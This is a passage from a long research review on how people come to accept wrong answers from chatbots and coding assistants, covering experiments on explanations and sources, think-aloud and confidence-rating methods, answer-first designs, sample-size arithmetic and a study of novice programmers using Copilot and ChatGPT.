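| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The experiment supported the suggestion that explanations persuade people. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The 4.6-point rise could be chance on its own, but when sources were present, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. Across answers with and without sources, participants agreed with about 80% of wrong answers that had an explanation and 73% of those that did not.

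Sources were more useful. Without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6.2 points. The researchers do not list the 6.2-point rise among their significant effects, but the effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. People agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers that had both, compared with 78.2% of those that had neither. This matters because chatbots usually explain their answers, whether or not they cite anything.

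The table's overall rates are weak evidence of what happens in everyday use. The researchers took their questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound right, and when Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with them more often than with the right ones. Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than ChatGPT had been on the video calls. The differences between the rows are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

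At least one answer in the scoring key is also debatable. Participants scored a point for agreeing that our eyes have more than a million moving parts. According to the reply marked as wrong, the eye has only a few parts that move separately, such as the six muscles that turn it. That seems reasonable. Some of the people counted as overrelying on that reply may instead have had a stricter idea of what a moving part is.

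A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), compared different kinds of explanation. People were given hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with answers that were right half the time. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%, much as in the Theta experiment. When people saw arguments both for and against, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and only 46.9% of wrong ones. This is promising, but each condition had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the drop of about seven points could easily be chance.

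### Inconsistencies were never randomised

The experiment gives much weaker support to the idea that inconsistencies put people on their guard. Kim and colleagues did not choose which explanations would contradict themselves. They read the finished explanations and found contradictions in three of the 12 written for wrong answers:

- Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
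- It claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.
- It claimed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. But the two sets of answers were to different questions. Many adults might doubt that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil without reading any figures, whereas few have a view on whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went into space first. The analysis compared average agreement without adjusting for the question, so differences between the questions may account for some or all of the 13.6-point gap.

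In a questionnaire at the end, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its replies were contradictory, and one had worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%. To test whether the gap is real, researchers could write two versions of every explanation, one with a contradiction and one without, and assign them at random. Even if the whole gap is real, people still accepted about seven in ten of the self-contradictory answers.

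Participants could write a follow-up question to Theta but never saw a reply, so the experiment did not test repeated prompting.

### How much do sources help?

People generally have to open sources for them to correct a belief, as they did for P2. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source for 25.8% of the replies that had them, compared with 63.8% in the think-aloud study, where talking to a researcher may have made people more careful.

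When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open a source, so part of that difference may reflect how careful they already were.

Counting clicks can also miss some of the help that sources give. One link under the reply denying that the eye has a million moving parts mentioned "over 2 million working parts" in its visible address. A participant could have read that and changed their answer without clicking, and the click record would then make it look as if they had ignored the sources.

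All the sources in the Theta experiment were real, and they tended to be accurate. Worse sources might persuade people without informing them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links made people trust the answers more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so readers may notice some bad references. They may spot a citation on the wrong subject at a glance, but a broken link looks normal until somebody clicks on it. Both results are ratings of trust, so they don't show how many people believed something false after reading an answer.

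Even showing people sources can fail to help them catch errors. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, two of which were planted errors. The participants judged every answer first on its own and then next to Google search results. With the results, they rejected fewer correct answers, but they accepted an average of 1.47 of the two errors, up from 1.00. The increase just missed statistical significance, and seeing each answer a second time may have contributed to it. Still, there was no sign that the search results helped people reject the errors, even though participants spent about twice as long on each answer.

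People outside a laboratory can also check an answer without using the chatbot's links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any website or other chatbot while answering six questions. The study's chatbot answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. The chatbot always supplied links, but only 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools were to those links. As in the Theta experiment, some people checked every answer and others checked none. How much they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer. Overreliance persisted even though checking was easy. The true rate of overreliance may be higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

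Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that language models were known to get wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, a problem that affects any study of natural errors. They had to write five of the six questions themselves.

### When people bring their own questions

Participants in these experiments didn't need the answers to questions such as what share of South Americans live in Brazil. Two other think-aloud studies asked people to look up things that mattered to them.

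In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) observed 27 people aged 19 to 80 as they searched for health information on Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Everyone researched whether the herb St John's wort is effective for depression, and then a question of their own. One person wanted to know whether to take two antibiotic pills after missing one. Another worried that the medicines prescribed to a 90-year-old grandmother after eye surgery might not all be safe.

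These personal questions produced much of the most detailed and passionate talk. They also showed that 15 of the 27 people used information from the AI tools despite doubting it, if it helped them search further. Some took keywords from ChatGPT and typed them into Google. A questionnaire only about trust would have underestimated how exposed these people were to the model's errors, because even an answer they distrust can determine what they search for next.

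About half the participants said they trusted information partly because they had come across it before. Wardle and colleagues connect this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have already heard, including false ones. The order of the tasks probably strengthened the effect. Participants searched Google first, then put the same question to ChatGPT and finally to Alexa, so they had already read about the subject when they reached ChatGPT. One participant trusted an answer because "it's echoing what I saw already". People may build up confidence this way at home too, but the study's design almost guaranteed that participants would have already seen information ChatGPT could repeat.

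In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), from City St George's, University of London, watched 16 PhD students and postdocs for half an hour each. The participants worked on tasks they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding papers or summarising one. The team did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

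Some participants knowingly let errors pass. One noticed that the model had named GPT-4 where the paper meant GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and carried on because it "kind of doesn't matter". The same person was strict about where a dataset had come from, because that was central to the task. In the Theta experiment, accepting a wrong answer always counted as overreliance, but this participant held no false belief, having seen the mistake and decided that it was not worth correcting.

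Others put off checking. Six said they would verify the information when they came to use it, for instance in a thesis. The half-hour recording cannot show whether they did, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the moment may never come. Even if it does, a participant may have forgotten which facts still needed checking. An experiment that asks for an answer within a minute or two cannot capture this delay, which may be one of the main ways false beliefs survive in real work.

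The study also describes an "illusion of relevance". Models often began a reply by paraphrasing the request, which led people to assume the rest would match it. One participant, P7, wanted papers about using storytelling to design things for people with health conditions. The model's first reply mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, but the papers it suggested were not really about that. P7 noticed only after the second reply, and at first suspected their own prompt, which had used the word "narratives". Every sentence in such a reply could be true, as in the first reply about parking on Mill Street.

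Checking could go wrong as well. P7 followed a link to a paper that a research tool called Consensus had wrongly labelled as a systematic review, believed the label, and discarded the paper because they did not want reviews. Another participant found one quotation in its source and did not check the next two. A log would show that both participants consulted a source, but the think-aloud record also shows what they concluded from it, and how one successful check could lead a participant to trust later quotations without checking them.

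### What is lost without an answer key

Neither study measured whether participants' final beliefs were true. Wardle and colleagues chose St John's wort because the science is unsettled, and they did not grade the answers to the personal questions. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the person who asked about antibiotics left with sound advice or a dangerous mistake, or whether any trust that person reported in the reply was justified.

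Wardle and colleagues' study has no answer key, which makes it impossible to calculate a rate of overreliance and harder to interpret the reasons people give. In the Theta experiment, sources counted as helpful because they reduced agreement with wrong answers. Almost all of Wardle and colleagues' participants said that citing sources was important, but we can't tell whether looking for sources led them to the truth or only made them feel better about what they had read. The study also has no screen recordings, so it depends on participants to describe accurately what was on their screens.

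The researchers knew how the tools worked, so they could still identify false beliefs about them, such as some participants' belief that ChatGPT just summarises Google. The City team could also see that a label was wrong or that a reference did not exist. But they would have needed specialists in subjects ranging from law to games studies to score everything their participants accepted, and some of the questions, such as which ideas to put in a research proposal, have no correct answer.

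A scored task with set questions, like the one that revealed P2's belief in the wrong board, shows when someone is mistaken but is much less realistic. It removes the user's own description of the problem, their reasons for caring about the answer and their freedom to check it later. Realistic tasks restore all of these, but the person's quickest judgements may still go unrecorded. Visani Scozzi and colleagues report that they could not see most of the fast decisions not to verify, because participants spoke only about the choices they were conscious of making.

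## Whether thinking aloud or being questioned changes what people believe

Visani Scozzi and colleagues could hear only about the checks that people knew they were skipping, so their record was incomplete. Talking would cause a worse problem if it made people check more than they normally do, because the recording would then accurately describe unusual behaviour. Participants in a think-aloud study talk throughout the session, and many also rate their confidence during it. Either activity could change what they believe.

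### Three levels of verbalisation

Ericsson and Simon sort spoken reports by how much extra thinking they require. At Level 1, people say thoughts that are already in words, as when Daniel mutters "no charge Sunday". At Level 2, they put into words a thought that was in another form. Daniel might picture the road and say "there's a space by her gate". At Level 3, they have to select, infer or explain. If Daniel has to say why he thinks he can park there, he must come up with a reason, which he may not have had until then.

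A person's next thought depends on the few items in short-term memory, perhaps four at a time. Speaking at Levels 1 and 2 does not change those items, so it should at most slow the person down. Explaining brings in new material, which can displace those items and change what the person thinks next.

Asking people to report only certain thoughts also counts as Level 3. In a study Ericsson and Simon give as an example, drivers had to call out every hazard they saw, so they had to constantly compare the road with their idea of a hazard. Asking chatbot users to speak up whenever a reply looks doubtful gives them a similar extra task, and may make them check replies more carefully than they usually would.

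Karpf ran one of the best early tests of the theory in 1973. People saw pairs of letters that differed in eight ways, such as size, colour and the shape of the border, and had to work out which feature decided the right answer. Forty people thought aloud during 15 of these problems while 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number, but those who spoke took about 50% longer. Everyone then did five more problems silently, and the groups again did equally well, so speaking had no detectable after-effect.

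Giving reasons had a much larger effect in experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had some people give a reason for every move. These people needed fewer moves than those who gave no reasons, and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment in 1971 and added a group who thought of their reasons without saying them. This group improved as much as the group who spoke, and neither group took longer than people who gave no reasons. So the benefit seems to have come from looking for a reason, rather than from speaking or spending more time on the puzzle.

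### Reporting a thought and reporting a cause

Ericsson and Simon were partly answering a well-known criticism of verbal reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked why they did something, they think of a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and report that.

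In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. No shopper gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly all of them said no.

Another study compared people's reports with onlookers' guesses. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then judged her and estimated how much each detail had influenced them. For judgements of her intelligence, their estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects. The correlations were only −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she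 seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. Onlookers who had never seen the file made very similar estimates, which were also accurate for intelligence and no better than the readers' for the other judgements. This suggests that both groups relied on the same common-sense ideas about what affects people's opinions. Critics have since objected to the study's statistics, and one reanalysis found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

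Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have known that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish. The studies also did not rule out that people can sometimes report their reasoning accurately, for instance if someone interrupts them partway through.

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had not asked people what they were thinking. A shopper who says "I'm looking at the weave on this one" is reporting a thought that is in her short-term memory as she speaks. If she says she chose the stockings because of the weave, she is reporting a cause. To know whether that is true, she would have to know what she would have chosen if the weave had been different, which she can't remember because it never happened. They also pointed out that many of the questions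 were asked after a delay, and that some were worded so that people could answer them without remembering anything.

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they currently feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to capture. If a user says "so it's free on Sunday" while thinking aloud, that is good evidence of how she read the reply at that moment. Her later claim that the model's confident tone persuaded her is much weaker evidence of why she believed it, even if she is sincere.

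Participants told Kim and colleagues that ChatGPT's explanations made them trust it, and the later experiment showed that explanations do persuade people. But Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to be right about such a plausible cause, and someone who had never used ChatGPT might well have guessed it.

People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high-school students for their views on busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in groups of three who agreed with each other, plus a fourth student whom the researchers had given arguments for the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked these initial supporters to recall their original views as accurately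 as possible, they remembered having been, on average, against busing. Students who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their earlier views accurately. None of the initial supporters said that the discussion had changed their mind.

Asking people after a conversation with a language model whether it changed their mind may therefore miss large changes. Measuring the belief both before and after the conversation is safer, provided that the first question does not itself affect what people take from the model.

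### What 94 studies found

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, 47 of these studies involved plain thinking aloud, with up to 1,995 people, and 27 asked for explanations, with up to 875. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03. People who gave explanations did better than those who worked silently, and speaking tended to lengthen tasks whatever the instructions were.

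A correlation of −0.03 is very small, equivalent to a gap of about three percentage points (such as 48.5% against 51.5%) between two equal-sized groups that succeed about half the time. Treating the 1,995 people as one large sample gives a margin of error of a little over four points either way. On average, plain thinking aloud therefore probably does not lower success by more than about seven points or raise it by more than one or two.

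The size of the benefit from explaining is less clear. Hertzum and Holmegaard write that explaining accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. That would be a correlation of nearly 0.5, which is surprisingly large, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on this figure. Explaining does not always help. Hertzum and Holmegaard also cite a computer simulation of fighting a forest fire in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who worked in silence.

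An average close to zero can also hide real effects on some people and tasks. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a study in which older adults gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of visual patterns when they thought aloud. Younger adults did not gain, and thinking aloud made no difference to other tasks, such as mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this when they tested it.

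Speaking can also make people worse at some tasks. In a 2010 study by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, people who thought aloud solved fewer spatial problems than people who worked silently, though they did just as well on verbal ones. Other researchers have found that speaking makes it harder to solve insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing them differently. In a related effect called verbal overshadowing, people who have described a face in words become worse at picking it out from a set of photographs. One explanation is that describing the face shifts people towards thinking in words and temporarily makes them worse at recognising things by sight.

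Verbal overshadowing need not contradict the theory. Ericsson (2002) discusses it within the same framework, whose procedures let people express their thoughts freely. Having to describe a face is an additional task, and may make people attend to features they would otherwise have ignored. The results on spatial problems are harder to explain this way, because people were only putting their own thoughts into words, which according to the theory should slow them down without making them fail.

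Language models usually reply in text, so the findings on spatial problems and faces matter less when people read those replies than when they judge an AI-generated chart or photograph. The theory predicts the least interference when thoughts are already in words.

### Thinking aloud in usability laboratories

Most of the evidence for thinking aloud comes from experiments in which researchers tell participants to say what they are thinking, and then prompt them only with "keep talking". People who test websites and software are often less strict. According to *Usability Testing*, a review of how the field runs its tests, many of them also make Level 3 requests, such as asking users about their feelings and expectations, and even for ideas on how to redesign the product.

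Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, compared the strict and loose versions of thinking aloud with silence. Eight people did two kinds of fact-finding task and two kinds that required some judgement, using the websites of two Danish television stations and two online bookshops. The strict version mainly made tasks take longer. With the loose version, people also moved between pages more, scrolled more within each page and reported a heavier mental workload.

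Eight people is a very small sample, but each person worked under all three conditions, so individual differences matter less. MeasuringU, a usability research company, notes that the experiment balanced everything except the order of the strict and loose versions. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the heavier workload. Practice is less likely to explain the longer times, because it normally makes people faster.

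In a study of a chatbot, researchers would probably count extra scrolling and page visits as signs of careful checking. If loose instructions cause this extra activity, studies that use them will make people look more careful than they are at home. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of how people interact with chatbot responses, used loose instructions, telling participants to think aloud but also to say why they were doing things and what they expected to happen. Such instructions may be a good way to learn what users want from a chatbot, but they are a poor way to measure how often users accept its mistakes.

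Asking people to explain themselves while thinking aloud does not always have a measurable effect. Zhao, McDonald and Edwards (2012), in *The Impact of two different think-aloud instructions in a usability test*, gave eight people a neutral instruction and another eight an instruction to include explanations, and found no difference in how well the two groups did the tasks. But with groups this small, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference.

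Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment illustrates the same difficulty. They had 32 people crack four-digit codes, as in the board game Mastermind, with up to eight guesses per code. Half the participants thought aloud under strict instructions. On some codes, people had 25 seconds for each guess, and on most of them a small matching task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. Each person attempted 24 codes, for a total of 768 attempts.

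The people who thought aloud cracked about 57% of the codes and the others about 49%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. The result therefore does not show that thinking aloud had no overall effect on success, and a gap of eight points would matter a great deal in a study of how often people accept wrong answers.

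The effect of thinking aloud depended on interruptions but not on time pressure. When interruptions appeared on the screen without a sound, people thinking aloud cracked 63% of the codes, compared with 39% for the others. Those thinking aloud also took longer to deal with interruptions (3.7 seconds against 3.4). Hertzum and Holmegaard could not fully explain the pattern, and they tested so many measures that some of these results may be due to chance. The results are still relevant to people who use a chatbot at work, because they also deal with messages and colleagues, while nearly all research on thinking aloud has people doing one thing at a time.

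*The impact of thinking aloud on usability inspection* describes a 2020 experiment with a task closer to spotting a model's mistakes. Analysts inspected a system for problems that its users would run into, either silently or while thinking aloud. The silent analysts predicted more problems, but a larger share of the predictions made while thinking aloud were accurate. Those who thought aloud also tended to look for problems by acting out a user's goals, while the silent analysts more often just searched through the system. Speaking seems to have changed people's judgments as well as how long they took. But the analysts knew they were looking for faults, whereas most people reading a chatbot's reply are looking for an answer.

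### Confidence ratings

A belief probe interrupts people less than continuous talking does. The most common probe asks people how confident they are in an answer. Double and Birney reviewed research on whether giving such ratings changes performance, and found that the ratings helped in some studies, hurt in others and made no difference in others.

In one of their own experiments, students did better on a test of visual patterns when they rated their confidence after every item, and they took no longer to finish. In a second experiment, with older adults, the ratings helped people who began with high confidence in their reasoning and harmed those who began with low confidence, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. If such gains and losses cancelled out, researchers who compared only averages would wrongly conclude that the ratings were harmless.

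The wording of the question seems to matter. In a later study, the effect appeared even when people rated their confidence about something irrelevant, such as whether two squares were the same colour. It was somewhat weaker when the question used "likely" instead of "confident". Double and Birney suggest that the word "confident" reminds people of how good they think they are at this kind of task. Asking "How likely is it that this answer is right?" may therefore be safer than asking "How confident are you?"

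Ratings had no effect in a study of general-knowledge questions, which are closer than visual patterns to what many people ask a chatbot. In another study, industry managers who gave ratings did better on easy items and worse on hard ones. But they were compared with managers from a separate study, so differences between the two groups could account for the result.

Ratings can also distort people's later judgement of their own performance. When Double and Birney asked people at the end of a reasoning task how well they had done, those who had rated each answer were less accurate than those who had not. Their estimates stayed closer to what they had predicted before starting, perhaps because the ratings drew their attention to their beliefs about themselves and away from how the task had gone.

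A rating collected after the final answer cannot change that answer, but it can affect the next one. Kim and colleagues' participants gave a rating at the end of each of their three tasks, so earlier ratings could have influenced their answers on the second and third. Researchers can test for this with little extra effort by asking a random half of the participants for ratings and comparing how often each half accepts wrong answers.

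### Answering before the AI does

Often the most useful thing to ask people is what they believe before they see the model's reply. Their answer shows whether the model misled them or they were already wrong, and asking beforehand avoids relying on their memory, which was poor among the students in the busing study. But committing to an answer may also change how people treat advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people answer first as one of several ways to make them think harder about an AI's suggestions.

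In their experiment, participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was not a language model, suggested what to replace and explained its choice. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something harmless.

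Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick judgements. In one design, people answered first and could then change their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, most of whom tried two different designs. The table shows which ingredient they chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

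| How people saw the AI's suggestion | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose correctly | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| With one of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | Not applicable |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. For the whole decision, including the choice of a replacement, people followed 26% of wrong suggestions with the forcing designs and 30% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

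We can't attribute the 16 points to answering first, because the figure combines all three designs and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. They cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. We can reasonably suspect that asking for an initial answer lowers overreliance, but this experiment does not show by how much, and people may react differently to a chatbot's fluent paragraph than to a list of ingredients.

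The trial of DeepSeek models planned in China faces this problem because it asks participants for a diagnosis both before and after they use their assigned tool. Answering the first question may make them less willing to defer to the model than someone who consults it about a sore stomach without first guessing the cause. Goethals and Reckman avoided much of this difficulty by asking for opinions a week or more before the discussion. Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen group of participants for a first answer and check whether their final answers differ from everyone else's.

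### From puzzles to a model's wrong answers

No published experiment appears to have compared people who think aloud with people who stay silent while both receive advice from a language model. The assumption that speaking makes no difference is based on the 2011 average, which comes largely from puzzles and other tasks in which people had to produce the answer themselves.

Someone solving a puzzle has to keep thinking to get an answer, whether or not they speak, while someone who has just read a chatbot's fluent reply already has an answer and can stop. Any small push to think further could therefore have more effect on people using a chatbot than on people solving a puzzle.

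Measuring only accuracy could also hide a change. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. Silent users accept 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Speaking makes users more suspicious of every answer, so they accept 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The silent users are correct on 80% of the questions the model got right and 30% of those it got wrong, an average of 55%. The speakers are correct on 70% and 40%, which also averages 55%. Speaking has not changed accuracy, but it has reduced overreliance by ten points, from 70% to 60%.

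Speaking takes extra time, which is another reason for doubt. Karpf's participants had little use for that time because everything they needed was on the slide, but a chatbot user who spends longer on a reply can notice a link and open it. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources far more often on video calls than a larger group did online. However, the two groups also differed in their tasks and in whether a researcher was watching, so the comparison doesn't show whether talking was responsible.

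Speaking could equally make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Many people read parts of a reply out loud when they think aloud, so they meet any false claims in those parts twice, and people tend to believe claims they have seen before. Talking also takes effort that they might otherwise have spent doubting what they read. Nobody knows which of these influences is strongest, or whether they cancel out.

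*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links a form of thinking aloud, typing one's reasoning to an AI, with later performance. People who put more of their reasoning into their messages during a game played better afterwards without the AI's help, with a correlation of about 0.3. The link remained when the researchers controlled for the length and number of messages. But people chose how much reasoning to type, and those who were already good at the game may have had more to say. While people still had the AI's help, typing more reasoning was not reliably linked to performance.

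### How many people a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign people to speak or to stay silent, show each of them a wrong answer from a language model and count how many accept it. Suppose that 70% of silent users accept it, and that researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% among those who think aloud. By convention, they would accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

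n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the fall. This gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group and 700 in total. Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study had 16 participants.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more people, because halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 65% would take about 1,370 people in each group. Even a test with 350 per group could not prove that speaking has no effect, because if 70% of both groups accepted the wrong answer, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points either way.

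Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because some people accept nearly everything and others hardly anything. Suppose each person judges four wrong answers, and the correlation between any two judgements by the same person is 0.2. Those four judgements then carry as much information as 2.5 judgements from separate people, since 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5, and about 140 people per group would be enough. The wrong answers would need to cover a range of subjects, or the result might depend on one especially convincing mistake.

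Running hundreds of think-aloud sessions would be less work than it sounds, because the main result is whether people accepted the answer, so nobody would have to transcribe what they said. But participants would need reminders to keep talking. In a 1968 version of the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the researchers asked for reasons only once, at the start, and the instruction made no difference during the practice puzzles. Ericsson and Simon suspect that people stopped following it. Hertzum and Holmegaard's experimenter reminded anyone who had been quiet for more than 30 seconds, and software could do the same.

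Two further groups would help to explain any difference. One would give reasons for their judgements, as in the looser style of thinking aloud. The other would stay silent and be unable to answer until the reply had been on screen for about as long as people thinking aloud typically spent on it. If this second group rejected as many wrong answers as the people who thought aloud, the extra time alone could explain the effect.

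## Novice programmers misled by code suggestions: speech and gaze recorded together

Programming tasks are easy to score because software can test whether a finished program works. They also suit eye tracking because the instructions, the model's suggestions and the person's own work all appear on one screen. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) used both advantages in *The Widening Gap*, an early study of beginners. They had 21 students think aloud while writing one program with AI help, and recorded where each student looked.

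The students were taking a first programming course at a small American university. They had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads whole numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more were positive or negative. They could use GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code as the student types and lets the student accept it with a keystroke. They could also use ChatGPT, which was open in a browser tab.

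Each student first practised thinking aloud on a trivial program, where the researchers asked them to explain their actions as well as say their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon would class such explanations as Level 3 verbalization. If the students kept explaining themselves during the main task, they may have been more careful than usual.

### Turning a recording into labels

Two researchers read the notes of each session while watching the screen recording with the student's gaze drawn over it. A red circle marked each fixation and grew the longer the student looked. The researchers labelled every line of the notes with a stage of problem solving, such as searching for a solution or evaluating one. They also labelled emotions, confidence, self-doubt, and five difficulties that Prather had identified in an earlier study of students working without AI.

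To find out how much the labels depended on who applied them, both researchers labelled the same sessions separately and calculated Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The researchers reached a kappa of 0.74 after four sessions and then worked independently. If they would have agreed on 20% of lines by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 79%.

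While labelling, they noticed three further difficulties that seemed to come from the AI tools:

- **Interruption:** the student cannot concentrate because suggestions keep appearing.
- **Mislead:** the tool leads the student down the wrong path.
- **Progression:** the student has fallen behind in the course but does not realise it, because of false confidence.

These labels are less dependable than the kappa suggests, because the researchers give no separate agreement score for them. The same people also interpreted speech and gaze together, so neither record was an independent check on the other. Thinking aloud may have caused some of the Interruption difficulty. Hertzum and Holmegaard found that people who are thinking aloud take slightly longer to deal with interruptions, and these students, one of whom told Copilot, "Oh, shut up," had to keep talking while it made suggestions.

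### How P21 came to expect four numbers

Only two students received the Mislead label. One of them, P21, came to believe that the user would enter exactly four numbers, although the instructions allowed any quantity. The table shows P21's words alongside the researchers' description of P21's gaze.

| What P21 did | What P21 said | Where P21 looked |
|---|---|---|
| Read the instructions and sample tests | "Okay, cool" | At the whole description |
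| Ignored a long Copilot suggestion that solved a different problem | Nothing reported | Not at the suggestion |
| Accepted five variables from Copilot, one per number, and deleted the fifth | "Did they say how many entries? I'm guessing it's just four entries." | Not reported |
| Wrote the same block of code four times, with Copilot's help | "That looks like that's it! Hope we're good." | Not reported |
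| Asked ChatGPT what was wrong | "I'm just gonna go to ChatGPT" | At the code in the reply, not the explanation |

The four-number program passed one of 25 tests. P21 realised it needed a loop, but wrote conditions that no number could meet, such as being both above and below zero. P21 then copied the structure of ChatGPT's code and passed every test just under 25 minutes after starting.

The gaze record shows that P21 never looked at the first suggestion, so that suggestion is unlikely to have misled them. P21 also skipped ChatGPT's explanation, and so repaired the program without reading what had been wrong with it. A recording of speech alone would have missed both facts. But we do not know where P21 was looking while accepting the five variables, which is when the false belief formed. Knowing this would help us judge whether P21 looked back at the instructions and misread them or didn't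 check them at all.

Prather and colleagues blame Copilot for the mistake, but their explanation is only partly convincing. Copilot offered five variables, so the number four must have come from the sample test, which contained four numbers. Copilot probably contributed the idea of storing each number separately. P21 also noticed that the number of entries was an open question, and guessed the answer. The researchers gave P21 a second label, Forming, for students who have the wrong idea of how to solve the right problem. Students in the earlier study had the same difficulty without AI.

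The evidence that Copilot misled the student is stronger for the other student, P11. P11 had correctly planned a loop before Copilot suggested adding up the numbers instead of counting them. The suggested line used a variable that did not exist yet, so P11 went back and created it. Much later, P11 correctly asked ChatGPT whether the total should go up by one each time, but ChatGPT wrongly told them to add the number itself.

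### Finishing without understanding

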